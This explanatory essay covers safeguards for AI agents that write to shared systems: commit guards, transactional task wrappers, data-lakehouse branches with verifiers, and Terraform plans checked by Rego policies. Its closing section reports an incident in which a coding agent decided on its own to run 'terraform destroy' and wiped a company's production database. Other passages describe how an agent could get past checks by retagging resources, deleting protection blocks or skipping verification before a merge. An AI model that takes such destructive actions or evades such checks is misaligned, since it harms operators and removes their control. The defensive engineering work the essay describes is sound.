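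The property that decides this is invariant confluence. Two servers start from the same valid state. One runs some transactions and reaches D₁, the other runs different ones and reaches D₂, and the invariant I holds at every step on both. The transactions are invariant confluent if merging the results always gives a valid state:

I(D₁) and I(D₂) together imply I(D₁ ⊔ D₂), where ⊔ is the merge.

Bailis and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. If it doesn't hold, any system that keeps the invariant must sometimes make transactions coordinate, reject requests that look valid locally, or let its copies of the data differ permanently.

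If every employee must belong to an existing department and transactions only insert rows, merging valid copies from two servers cannot break the rule. Each employee's row comes from a copy that also contains the employee's department, and the merge keeps all rows from both copies. If transactions can also delete departments, the merge can break the rule, because one server could delete an empty department while the other adds an employee to it.

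Two servers can break the on-call rule by each removing a different doctor. They could not break it if they only added doctors, so confluence depends on the operations as well as the rule.

A daily cap on refunds also fails. If the day's total is 9,700 and the cap is 10,000, two servers can each approve a refund of 200 and record 9,900, but the true total is 10,100. Bailis and colleagues describe how to avoid a similar problem with unique ID numbers by letting each server assign numbers only from its own range. Similarly, two agents could each get a daily refund budget of 5,000, so each check would need only that agent's total. However, the check would wrongly refuse refunds when one agent has used up its budget and the other has money left.

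Bailis and colleagues advise users who can't be sure that their list of invariants is complete to use serializable transactions instead.

### When the agent read the state minutes ago

An agent may read a row, reason for minutes and call other tools before it writes, whereas an ordinary application may read and write within milliseconds. Keeping one transaction open for that long would block other users or make an abort more likely. If the read and the write run as separate transactions, serializable isolation cannot ensure that the data behind the agent's decision is still current when it writes, because the transaction that read the data has already committed.

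The remedy is to repeat the check in the statement that makes the change. Suppose an agent read that a request for a role had been approved. It can write:

```sql
update principals set role_granted = true
where id = 42 and approval = 'APPROVED' and role_granted = false;
```

If somebody has withdrawn the approval in the meantime, the statement changes no rows. A common alternative is to give each row a version number that increases with every change, and to write only if the number hasn't changed since the agent read the row. This blocks the grant if the approval was withdrawn, but also if somebody has only added an audit note.

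In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared conditions of this kind, which they call commit guards. A guard is precise if it blocks every write that an intervening change has made unsafe and allows every write that is still safe.

The researchers defined sixteen operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused artifact, rotating a key and granting a role. They ran each operation under one clean condition and five faults, including stale reads, timeouts after a successful write and concurrent policy changes. Every fault had a harmful version and a matching harmless version. Three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, produced 3,456 proposals in a simulator. The researchers replayed each proposal under every guard, so the comparison did not depend on a model answering the same way twice.

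They then implemented the operations on PostgreSQL 18.1. In the strictest tests, a second writer made its change between the check and the write. A separate checker judged the stored results. The table gives the outcomes of 3,520 scripted decisions per method, in which the proposed action was always right for the state the agent had seen.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless races blocked | Safe completions | Median latency |
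|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write without a check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Block if anything in the system changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Block if the row's version changed | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Re-check the actual conditions | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
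| Lock the row first | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

The 45.5% includes every race in which the other change invalidated the action, so a separate check just before the write did not help under this timing. The safe completions include cases where the other writer produced the correct final state. Locking scores highest because it makes the other writer wait until the agent has finished.

Replaying the models' proposals showed that a version check can fail if the guard uses the version number the model wrote in its proposal. With that number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, Phi-4-mini wrote a different number from the one it had seen. For example, if it saw version 17 but wrote 18, and a harmful change then moved the row to version 18, the check passed. There were no unsafe writes when the software around the model kept the number from the original read.

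Re-checking the conditions works only if the list of conditions is complete. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions did not cover, and all five got through in every trial. One was deleting an artifact that another table had just begun to reference. They made the delete statement search for references, which caught those already committed. But when another transaction was inserting a reference at the same moment, the deletion still went through in all 100 trials, which is write skew again, across two tables. They prevented this by making both writers lock the artifact's row first, and by searching for references in a new statement once the lock was held. Median deletion time rose from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

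With randomly timed writers, a separate check before the write did much better, with at most 0.2% unsafe writes, because little time passes between the check and the write. The agent's thinking takes longer, and with sixteen writers and a 0.3-second pause, unchecked writes were unsafe on up to 66.0% of attempts. False refusals by a version check rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%. Version checks on busy rows could do worse in practice, because agents that think for minutes would give other writers far more time to change the row.

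The researchers also tested what models do after a refusal, using 1,839 cases in which no retry was safe. Models retried in 48.2% of cases when they were told only that the version had changed and were given a possibly outdated copy of the data. With current data, they retried in 26.6%. The rate fell to 5.2% when the message also explained that a precondition had failed, and to 1.6% when it named the precondition. This last drop was smaller than the five points the researchers had set in advance as a meaningful difference. An error that names the broken rule, like Oracle's, probably helps, but it helps most when the model also gets current data.

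The researchers chose the mix of harmful and harmless changes, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents fail in production. The models were also small, and the same team developed the guard and the checker for the same tasks. The ranking of the guards is more informative because it follows from what each guard compares.

### Transactions for a whole task

A commit guard protects a single write, but some violations appear only across several calls. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs containing an API key, summarizes them and prepares a Slack message from the summary. Each call is reasonable on its own, but together they may reveal the key.

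Cordon runs the task as one transaction. File changes go into a shadow copy of the workspace, and messages and other external requests wait in an outbox. Cordon also records which results came from which inputs. When the task is ready to commit, Cordon validates all of this together, then either applies the file changes and releases the outbox, or discards both.

Cordon's commit rule is a formula that allows a transaction to commit only if it is valid, its external effects are still waiting and its file changes are recoverable. Ordinary code enforces the last two conditions for tools that go through Cordon. Validity depends on nine invariants, stated mostly in English. One is that no recorded path leads from secret data to an unauthorized destination. This can be tested precisely on the recorded graph, but the test misses any dependence that the system failed to record. Chen and colleagues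 offer no proof that the implementation satisfies the nine invariants, and say that they do not mean "a formal semantic execution model". None of the invariants concerns what a second transaction is doing at the same time, so they would not prevent the doctors' write skew.

Cordon blocked all 45 risky workflows in its own paper's tests, while adapted versions of existing defences blocked 14 before commit. The workflows closely follow the risks that the invariants describe, so the perfect score mostly confirms that the implementation works as designed. On harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. When a person approved every transaction, the average risky workflow took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6.

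*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) relies much more on models. It reinterprets the four classic guarantees of database transactions (atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability) for agents. Under its definition of semantic isolation, concurrent agents cause no "semantically invalid interference" and the result matches one permitted by a declared policy. The paper doesn't formally define invalid interference. It also proposes training a language model to choose the policy for each task. For instance, agents with unrelated subtasks might get separate resources, while agents working on the same code would use branches and merge them.

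The decision to commit a step also depends on models. Sun and colleagues' system retries a step if the code fails, a language model's critique finds a problem, or a confidence score crosses a threshold. To compute the score, a small model estimates how probable the generated code is with and without the evidence the agent has gathered. If the evidence makes too little difference, the system treats the code as unsupported. Zheng and colleagues tested a different measure, the confidence that models stated in words, and found it close to useless for separating safe proposals from unsafe ones. Neither measure can detect that somebody changed a row after the model read it.

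One part of their system mechanically discards the files and context of a failed step. Removing this part lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3% on one group of data analysis tasks. Over all 104 tasks, the full system scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for the coding agent Claude Code with the same underlying model. These results support validating steps and discarding the failures, but the experiments did not test agents writing to shared data concurrently, so they are not evidence for semantic isolation between agents.

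### Effects that a rollback cannot undo

A database can roll back an uncommitted change, but it cannot recall a payment that has reached another bank. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed handling long tasks as sagas. A saga divides the task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which commits immediately, and pairs the steps with compensating actions C₁, C₂ and so on. If step k fails, the system runs the compensating actions from Cₖ₋₁ back to C₁. For an online order, the steps might reserve the stock, charge the card and book a courier. If no courier is available, the system refunds the card and then releases the stock.

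Undoing a saga's completed step, for example by refunding a charge, does not restore the original state. The customer's statement shows both the charge and the refund, and another buyer may have seen the item as sold out. Because other transactions can see the results of each step, every invariant has to hold after every step. A database can postpone checking the rule that each team needs a player until the end of a transaction, but not until the end of a saga.

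A compensating action is also subject to the rules. If the day's refunds total 9,950 and the cap is 10,000, the saga cannot refund a charge of 100, and the order stays half undone. The operator has to reserve part of the cap for compensating actions or write an exception into the specification.

Some effects have no adequate compensation, such as a message that has revealed an API key. Delaying these effects until all the checks have passed is safer, and Cordon's outbox is designed to do this. However, a payment still in the outbox has no confirmation number, so a later step that needs the number can't run in the same transaction.

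A crash can also leave it unclear whether a payment went out. Cordon gives each external effect an idempotency key, a code that identifies repeated requests so that they don't take effect twice. After a crash, it resends a dispatched effect only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise it leaves the case for audit or compensation.

Sometimes an agent acts correctly on information that later turns out to be wrong. *MemTX* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes a support agent that refunds an order because a lookup tool wrongly reported it as eligible. The MemTX system manages the memory that agents share and blocks irreversible tool calls while certain uncommitted records are pending. If an agent retracts a fact, MemTX traces everything derived from it. It logs reversible actions as needing compensation, which somebody still has to carry out, and logs a refund that has already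 gone out as a "leaked" effect. MemTX classifies each tool permanently as reversible or irreversible, so it cannot represent a payment that the sender can cancel until it settles.

Li and colleagues checked their implementation exhaustively over 5.5 million states, with up to four records and three concurrent transactions, and found no violations. The rule they checked for the riskiest transactions requires at least one fully validated record in the data the agent can see, but not that the refund was based on that record.

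## The Bauplan lakehouse: agents work on a branch and merge after checks

Cordon makes an agent's file changes in a shadow copy and applies them only after its checks pass. The same approach can work for large analytic datasets if copying them takes little time and storage. Bauplan Labs sells a data platform built around this idea. Its staff wrote or co-wrote the papers that describe the platform, so the usage figures and speed comparisons in them come from the vendor.

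### How a pipeline leaves tables half updated

A lakehouse keeps analytic tables as files in cloud storage, where separate programs read and write them. Bauplan uses Apache Iceberg, an open table format in which every change to a table produces a new snapshot, or fixed version, of that table. An ordinary relational database, called the catalog, records which snapshot is current. Switching a table to a new snapshot takes one update to the catalog, so readers see either the old version or the new one, never a mixture.

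That guarantee applies to one table at a time, but most writes in a lakehouse come from pipelines, which build several tables in sequence. One step may be a SQL query and the next a Python function on another machine, and no single database transaction includes every step.

Suppose a pipeline rebuilds two tables every night. The orders table holds the cleaned orders, and the revenue table adds up their value by region. Their totals must match, and last night both were 1,000. Tonight a new order of 200 arrives. The pipeline writes the new orders table, which now totals 1,200, and crashes before it updates the revenue table. Each table is valid by itself, but a dashboard that reads both shows totals of 1,200 and 1,000, with no sign that the run failed.

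### Branch, test, merge

Bauplan prevents this with concepts borrowed from Git. A data commit, called a "commit" in the rest of this section, records which snapshot every table had at one moment. A branch is a movable pointer to a commit. The branch called main is production, so a change takes effect for other users when it reaches main. A merge applies one branch's table changes to another in a single catalog update.

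Sheng, Montana and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Correct-by-Design Lakehouse*, describe what happens when somebody runs a pipeline on a branch B:

1. Bauplan creates a temporary branch B′ from B.
2. The pipeline writes its tables to B′.
3. Bauplan runs any data tests on B′.
4. If neither the code nor the tests raise an error, Bauplan merges B′ into B and deletes it. Otherwise B stays as it was, and B′ remains open for debugging.

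With the two tables from the example, a failed run and a successful one look like this:

| Step | Temporary branch: orders / revenue | Main: orders / revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 starts | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Run 1 writes orders | 1,200 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Run 1 crashes | 1,200 / 1,000 (branch kept) | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Run 2 starts on a new branch | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
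| Run 2 writes both tables | 1,200 / 1,200 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Test passes, Bauplan merges | deleted | 1,200 / 1,200 |

Publishing both tables at once doesn't guarantee that they agree. If the second step has a bug that omits a region, the run finishes without an error and publishes totals of 1,200 and 1,150, unless a test in step 3 compares them. That test needs two sums, which Oracle's assertions don't allow. In Bauplan, the test can be any program because it runs on finished tables.

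It also matters who runs the test. *GitLake* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample script in which an agent creates a development branch, runs a pipeline there, calls a verification function and then merges into main. An agent that writes such a script can leave out the verification, so the check is binding only if the agent has no permission to merge into main. *Trustworthy AI in the Agentic Lakehouse* (Tagliabue, Bianchi and Greco, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement, in which an engineer registers the test with the platform, the platform runs it, and the engineer confirms the merge.

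### Proof-carrying code

The test on the branch was inspired by proof-carrying code, which Necula and Lee (1996) proposed in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* as a way for the kernel, the core of an operating system, to safely run machine code from an untrusted source. The kernel, as the code's consumer, publishes a safety policy, and the producer attaches a formal proof that the code obeys it. The kernel checks the proof and then runs the code without further checks.

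In one of their examples, the kernel keeps a tag and a data word for each process. A process may install code that reads both but writes the data word only if the tag is not zero. A tool works backwards through the machine instructions, much as one derives a weakest precondition, and produces a formula that is true only if every memory access is allowed. For code that tests the tag before writing, the formula is roughly "if the tag is not zero, this write is permitted", which follows from the policy. The producer must prove the formula, and the consumer recomputes it from the code it received, so a proof about a different program is useless.

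Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. For a set of network packet filters, small programs that select which packets to pass on, the kernel's one-time validation of each proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds. Necula and Lee called automating the search for proofs one of the most serious obstacles to wide use, though they did automate it for these filters, which contained no loops. As Necula explains in *Proof-Carrying Code*, the consumer has to trust only its own policy and the simple program that checks proofs, not the producer or the tool that found the proof.

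This division of labour would suit agents well, because an agent could spend hours looking for a proof and nobody would have to trust its reasoning.

### What the 2025 prototype checks

*Safe, Untrusted, "Proof-Carrying" AI Agents* (Tagliabue and Greco, October 2025) applied the idea to agents that repair failed pipelines. Most of the title comes from *Safe, Untrusted Agents Using Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula and Lee, 1998). The added quotation marks around "proof-carrying" are appropriate because the prototype uses tests rather than proofs. The agent supplies a branch with the repaired tables, and a verifier, a function that the data's owner writes, reads the branch and returns true or false. Tagliabue and Greco acknowledge that such verifiers check what the business needs from the tables more than they check formal properties.

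A verifier checks only the tables on one branch, whereas a proof about a packet filter covers every packet the filter will ever receive. Each later run of the repaired pipeline therefore needs its own test. A weak verifier also lets bad repairs through. For example, if it checked only that a table was not empty, it would accept a repair that lost half the rows.

For the demonstration, Tagliabue and Greco used a two-step pipeline that joins New York taxi trips to a table of taxi zones. They deliberately made it fail with a package mismatch like the one that crashed programs using pandas when NumPy 2.0 came out. The agent ran in smolagents, an open-source framework, and connected to Bauplan through a Model Context Protocol server. It had tools to read logs, query tables, create branches and start runs. The researchers could switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Together AI.

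In a sample run, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 read the logs, queried the data, changed the declared packages, and tested its repair on debugging branches. Tagliabue and Greco write that models differed greatly in success rate, token use and number of tool calls, but they give no figures. They name GPT-5-mini as a model that failed, and report that failures did not disrupt the lakehouse. They present the work as a demonstration of feasibility, not a benchmark. It shows that a failed repair can leave production unaffected, but it does not measure how often a wrong repair gets past a verifier.

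A later benchmark, *Skill Issues* (Schneider, Ghilardi and colleagues, 2026), contains a much stricter verifier. More than half of its 780 data tasks change data. In one, the agent must build a table of subway trips with one row for each pair of stations. The checking script confirms that the table exists on the agent's own branch and not on main, computes the expected table from the source data, and compares the two in full. This catches any error in the result, apart from rounding differences, but it requires someone to have already written the correct query. That is realistic for a repair, where the intended output is often known, but much less so for a new analysis.

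A language model generated the tasks and their scripts, and experts reviewed a sample. Schneider and colleagues used the checks to improve the written instructions that agents receive, which raised the average share of checks passed on unseen tasks by 12.0%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the only model. This is evidence that the checks can distinguish better work from worse. It doesn't measure how much protection the checks provide, because an agent can pass most of the checks on a task and still produce a table unfit to publish.

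### Table contracts

Some errors can be detected without a finished table. If a source column changes from whole numbers to decimals, a SQL step may still run, but a later Python step that expects whole numbers fails. Sheng, Montana and colleagues therefore let each step declare a contract that specifies the columns in its input and output tables, each column's type and whether its values may be missing.

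Bauplan uses the contracts at three points. While somebody is writing the code, an ordinary type checker can find mismatches. Before a run, the planner compares each step's declared output with the next step's declared input. During the run, the worker checks the table a step produced against its contract before storing it.

*Not Your Usual Type(s)* (Montana, Marc and colleagues, 2026) shows that the last two checks catch different errors. If a step's contract no longer lists a column that a later step needs, the planner rejects the pipeline. If the contract still lists the column but the code drops it, only the worker can detect the error, because a Python step may contain any code. The planner's check is a small proof that covers all data fitting the declarations, while the worker's check tests one table.

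Montana and colleagues described this version as a beta in July 2026. They hope to add proofs about SQL steps. For example, a program could prove, without running the query, that if a column has no missing values and the query groups rows by it, that column has no missing values in the result. The constraints they describe apply to single columns, such as requiring a ticket class to be 1 or 2. The rule that orders and revenue have equal totals still needs a separate test.

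### A counterexample to the transaction model

Sheng, Montana and colleagues also wrote a formal model of branches and runs in Alloy, a tool that searches small instances of a system for one that breaks a stated property. In the model, a commit maps tables to snapshots, a branch points to one commit, and a run writes its planned tables one by one. The model assumes that each single write is atomic. It doesn't represent the contents of tables, so it can reveal a mix of old and new versions but not a wrong total in a table.

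Alloy found a way to get such a mixture into main without any run breaking the four-step protocol. In terms of the example:

1. A run writes the new orders table and crashes, which leaves its branch open with totals of 1,200 and 1,000.
2. An agent finds this branch and creates its own branch from it.
3. The agent does other work there, successfully.
4. The agent merges its branch into main, and the half-finished update goes with it.

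The simplest remedy is to hide the branches of failed runs, as PostgreSQL hides the changes of an aborted transaction. Sheng and colleagues hesitate to do this because, if the first step of a long pipeline succeeded, a repaired run could start from its result instead of computing it again. In the July paper, they recommend this shortcut to agents and leave the counterexample to future work.

A test that compared the two totals before every merge into main would have stopped the agent in the example. But if each pipeline has its own tests, the agent's unrelated work would be tested only on its own tables. A rule that must always hold in production should therefore be attached to the main branch, and Bauplan should check it whichever pipeline the changes come from.

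### When main has moved

Even a complete test on the branch can have an out-of-date result by the time of the merge. Suppose every order must come from a region listed in a third table. One agent's branch removes the region North, which has no orders, while another agent's branch imports an order from North. Both branches pass the test, but after both merge, main has an order from an unlisted region, which is the same write skew that can occur between transactions.

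The published protocol tests B′ before the merge but does not test the merged tables. Sheng and colleagues report only about ten merge conflicts per 100,000 attempts. They attribute this to the tables being generated by code, so conflicts arise only when two parties change the code at the same time. The low rate is good for productivity, but it excludes cases like the missing region, where the system detects no conflict.

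A sound procedure would first merge main's latest changes into the branch and test the result. It would then merge the branch into main only if main still pointed to the commit included in the test, and otherwise start again. If main changes often, a slow test might have to run many times. The platform could avoid most of these reruns by repeating the test only when a table that the test reads has changed.

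Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) regard the general problem as open. In *Supporting Our AI Overlords*, which calls for databases designed for agents, they argue that many agents will try out alternatives in parallel, and that the agents' branches will have to be reconciled with each other as well as with the main line. They want new isolation models for this but do not yet supply them.

### What the method costs and where it stops

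The main advantage of a data branch is that tests can read the tables the agent's code produced, so nobody has to predict what the code will do. A check on Railway's volumeDelete, by contrast, needed a correct model of the operation, including what happened to the backups.

This is practical only if creating a branch takes little time and storage. In Bauplan, a new branch is just another pointer, and only changed data takes up new storage. Sheng and colleagues report that 95% of branch creations take no more than about 80 milliseconds, and that merges also change only the catalog. Their usage figures are harder to interpret. The total number of branches is in the millions in the February paper but in the hundreds of thousands in the July paper, which also reports that users create hundreds of thousands of branches a week.

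Agents seem to use branches heavily. At Neon, a cloud database service, Liu and colleagues observed that agents created 20 times as many branches as people and performed 50 times as many rollbacks. In their example, an agent looking for a new crew for a delayed flight tries several plans, each with dozens of updates, before a person chooses one. They think existing systems are still far from supporting thousands of nearly identical copies at once.

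Creating a branch takes little compute, but the pipeline still has to run in full before anyone can test its output, and a strict test may repeat much of that computation. According to the February paper, its protocol suits large jobs better than very frequent small updates, so it would be a poor fit for an agent that issues refunds all day. Human review also takes time. It will probably become the bottleneck if a person has to approve every merge, according to the July paper, which would leave more of the protection to the automated tests.

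A branch also contains only data. Bauplan runs pipeline steps without internet access and reads and writes data for them, so a step can't send an email or call a payment service, but the agent that wrote the step may have other tools that can. People can revert a table to an earlier version, as Tagliabue and Greco point out, but this doesn't refund customers whom a billing program has already charged using the wrong version.

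## Terraform: testing an infrastructure plan against policy before it is applied

Branching a running cloud system is harder and more expensive than branching a table in Bauplan, because servers and databases are billed by the hour and a trial copy would need its own addresses, credentials and data. Checks on infrastructure changes therefore usually rely on a prediction of what will change, often a Terraform plan.

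### From configuration to plan

Infrastructure as code means describing cloud resources in text files and letting a program create, change or delete the real resources to match. Teams can review and version these files like other code. Terraform, made by HashiCorp, had 62% of the market for such tools in 2025, according to a figure cited in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan et al., 2025).

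Terraform's configuration files describe the infrastructure that engineers want. Its state file records the resources Terraform manages, with their identifiers and the attributes it last read. The actual resources are in the cloud, which has no central list of them, so a program can look up a server only if it already has a record of it.

The command `terraform plan` first updates the state by reading each resource recorded in it. It then compares the state with the configuration and proposes changes. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* gives the rules for each resource:

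| In the configuration | In the state | Planned action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Create |
| No | Yes | Delete |
| Yes, with changed arguments | Yes | Update in place |
| Yes, with changes the cloud's API cannot make in place | Yes | Delete and create again |

The command `terraform apply` carries out the plan through a provider, a plug-in that turns each action into calls to a cloud's API. Terraform works on up to ten resources at once by default. Because an apply is not a transaction, each change takes effect as soon as the cloud makes it, and the finished changes stay in place if the apply stops halfway. The whole set of changes can be inspected only between plan and apply.

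Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source program that evaluates rules in a language called Rego, can run at that point. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, a tutorial, saves the plan, converts it to JSON and passes it to OPA. With the apply added, the sequence is:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan.binary
terraform show -json tfplan.binary > tfplan.json
opa exec --decision terraform/databases/deny --bundle policy/ tfplan.json
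terraform apply tfplan.binary
```

A script runs the last command only if OPA reports no violations. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, can do this itself, using rules written in Rego or in Sentinel, HashiCorp's own policy language. According to HashiCorp's *Defining OPA Policies*, HCP Terraform evaluates OPA rules on its own infrastructure, so an agent that starts a run there cannot skip them by editing a script. An advisory Sentinel rule only warns, while a mandatory one stops the apply. An authorized person can override a "soft" mandatory rule but not a "hard" one.

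### Refusing a plan that deletes a database

Suppose an agent has the task of encrypting a company's storage. It finds a production database on RDS, Amazon's managed database service, and adds `storage_encrypted = true` to its configuration. The edit looks like a pure improvement. But RDS sets encryption when it creates a database and cannot switch it on afterwards, so Terraform plans a replacement. Shortened, the plan looks like this:

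```json
{"resource_changes": [{
  "address": "aws_db_instance.orders",
  "type": "aws_db_instance",
  "change": {
    "actions": ["delete", "create"],
    "before": {"storage_encrypted": false, "tags": {"env": "production"}},
    "after":  {"storage_encrypted": true,  "tags": {"env": "production"}},
    "replace_paths": [["storage_encrypted"]]
  }}]}
```

The new database would have the same settings and none of the data. This Rego rule refuses the plan:

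```rego
package terraform.databases

database_types := {"aws_db_instance", "aws_rds_cluster"}

deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type in database_types
    "delete" in r.change.actions
    r.change.before.tags.env == "production"
    msg := sprintf("%s: plan deletes a production database", [r.address])
}
```

The rule adds a message to the set `deny` whenever a resource `r` satisfies every condition in the braces, as `aws_db_instance.orders` does in this plan. If the agent had only enlarged the disk, the action would have been `["update"]` and the plan would have passed. Removing the database from the configuration would have made the action `["delete"]`, and the plan would have failed.

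HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview* explains that plans list a replacement as two actions so that programs can find every deletion by looking for "delete". A rule that compared the whole list with `["delete"]` would miss replacements, including the encryption case. The `replace_paths` field identifies the argument that forced the replacement, and the error message to the agent could include it.

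The rule has a gap of its own. In Rego, a reference to a missing field is undefined, and a rule with an undefined condition does not fire. An agent could therefore delete a production database that nobody had tagged. It is safer to replace the line about the tag with this one:

```rego
    not r.change.before.tags.env == "staging"
```

The rule now blocks the deletion of any database that lacks a staging tag, including untagged ones. Both versions read the tag from `before` because a deleted resource has no `after` value.

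An agent that edits the configuration can also edit the tags. It could change a database's tag from "production" to "staging" in one plan and delete the database in the next. Both plans would pass, because the first only updates the database and the second deletes one tagged "staging". To prevent this, the rule's author can forbid changes to the tag or keep the list of production databases in a file the agent cannot write. OPA accepts other data along with the plan, such as the user's identity or facts about the running cloud. With a list of backups, it could enforce the rule PocketOS needed, which permits a deletion only if a recent copy exists elsewhere.

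Rego can count and add, unlike Oracle's assertions. OPA's tutorial uses this to limit how much a plan may change without human review. Creating a group of automatically scaled servers adds 10 points to the plan's score, and deleting one adds 100. Creating a single server adds 1 point, and deleting one adds 10. A plan passes if its score is below 30 and it doesn't change Amazon's access management (IAM). For example, a plan that creates one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while a plan that creates three groups and one server scores 31 and fails.

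As written, the tutorial's policy would approve the deletion of a production database because it assigns no score to databases. Its condition on access management also does not work as described. It matches only resources whose type is exactly `aws_iam`, but the real types have longer names, such as `aws_iam_group`. A plan that only created an administrator would therefore score zero and pass. The example is a teaching aid, but it also shows why rules need their own tests, whether a person or a model translated them from prose.

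### What the plan leaves out

Many values do not exist until the cloud creates the resource. In the tutorial's plan for one new server, 28 attributes are unknown, including whether the server will have a public internet address. A rule that rejects servers with `associate_public_ip_address` set to true would allow this plan, but the network's default settings might still give the server a public address.

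The plan marks such attributes in the `after_unknown` field, so a sound rule can refuse any plan in which the value is unknown. The agent can then explicitly set the value to false and try again. Some values can't be set in advance, such as an identifier the cloud assigns, and refusing every unknown would permanently block harmless plans. Terraform can test these values with a postcondition, such as a check that a server's disk is encrypted, but only after creating the resource. If the check fails, Terraform doesn't change other resources that depend on the server, but the unencrypted disk already exists.

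Changes made outside Terraform cause a different problem, called drift. Yang and colleagues report that engineers bypass Terraform to fix incidents quickly, tune performance or debug. If an engineer closes a network port through the web console during an attack, the configuration still has the port open, and the next plan includes reopening it. Reopening the port is an ordinary update, so a rule about deletions would not block it. The plan's JSON lists detected drift separately, so a policy could block plans that undo such changes until somebody has updated the configuration.

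Terraform detects drift only in resources recorded in its state. It does not detect a server that somebody created by hand, so no rule on the plan can cover that server. Yang and colleagues built NSync, which finds changes made outside Terraform in the cloud's log of API calls and uses a language model to add them to the configuration. On 372 test scenarios, NSync's first attempt was right 80% of the time, compared with 49% for a standard Claude agent. With that error rate, NSync's edits need to be checked too.

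Applying a plan can also have effects that the plan does not list. Deleting an RDS database deletes its automated backups by default, but the plan does not show this because the backups are not Terraform resources. A rule can require the AWS provider's argument `delete_automated_backups = false`, which keeps the backups, but only if the rule's author knows about the default. Railway's API also deleted backups along with the data.

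An agent can put arbitrary commands into the configuration with a provisioner, a block that runs a program during an apply. That program could call the cloud's API to delete a database, and the list of resource changes would show only the harmless resource to which the provisioner belongs. Provisioners appear elsewhere in the JSON, so a policy can refuse them. Terraform's "external" data source runs a program while Terraform computes the plan, so the planning step should have credentials that can read the cloud but not change it.

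### Applying the plan that passed

OPA's verdict applies only to the plan it checked, so Terraform must apply that same plan. Without the `-out` option, `terraform plan` creates what HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* calls a speculative plan, and a later `terraform apply` computes a new one. If anything has changed in the meantime, the new plan may contain a deletion that OPA never checked. When given a plan saved with `-out`, Terraform performs only the changes listed in that file, according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*. It does so without prompting for confirmation, so the policy check may be the last chance to block those changes.

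A saved plan can also go out of date. According to HashiCorp, HCP Terraform discards a saved plan if another run modifies the state before somebody confirms the plan. As with the version checks on database rows, any change to the state invalidates the plan, whether or not the change is harmful. A change made through the cloud's console does not alter the state file, so it does not trigger the discard.

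The checker should also create the plan itself instead of accepting one from the agent, because the agent's plan can be wrong. An agent can plan against the wrong state file, or speed up planning with `-refresh=false`, which skips reading the real resources.

Terraform has its own protection, a setting called `prevent_destroy`, which makes it reject any plan that would destroy or replace the resource. This setting would have stopped the encryption edit without any Rego. But it is part of the resource's configuration, and Terraform does not record it in the state. If an agent deletes the block that describes the database, it deletes the protection too, and Terraform destroys the database. The Rego rule still works in that case because it checks the plan and can be stored where the agent has no access.

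### The DataTalks.Club deletion

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code destroyed the production systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs data engineering courses. Alexey Grigorev, the engineer in charge, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. He wanted to move another website to Amazon's cloud and added it to the Terraform setup that already ran the course platform. The agent had advised keeping the two sites in separate setups, but sharing one saved 5 to 10 dollars a month.

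The deletion took several steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With an empty state, Terraform planned to create everything again. He noticed the long list and cancelled the apply, but some duplicates already existed.
2. He asked the agent to find and delete the duplicates with Amazon's command-line tool.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old Terraform folder, including its state file, to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state with the old one, which listed the real course platform.
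4. The agent decided that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of production.

The database held two and a half years of coursework, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. The automated snapshots disappeared with the database. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours later.

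The Rego rule would have allowed the plan in step 1, because that plan created resources and deleted none. A limit on the number of new resources could have caught it, as could a rule that the plan's prior state must contain the production database. In step 2 there was no plan to check, since the agent called the cloud's API directly. The rule would have caught step 4, because `terraform destroy` computes a plan to delete everything in the state before applying it, and that plan included the database. The safer version of the rule would have refused the plan even if the database had no tag.

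The agent ran Terraform on Grigorev's computer with credentials that could delete anything, so a policy would have been binding only if it were enforced between those credentials and the cloud. The rule might also have blocked the clean-up that Grigorev wanted, because a duplicate database built from the same configuration would have had the same tags as the original. That mistaken block would still have been useful, since somebody would have had to check which database was about to be deleted.

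By Grigorev's account, production was deleted only after the agent had restored the correct state file. The small setup mistake on a new laptop that Fortune (2026) blames therefore explains the duplicates but not the deletion. Once the file was restored, Terraform's record of the platform was accurate and the destroy plan correctly predicted what would be deleted, but nobody checked the plan against a rule.

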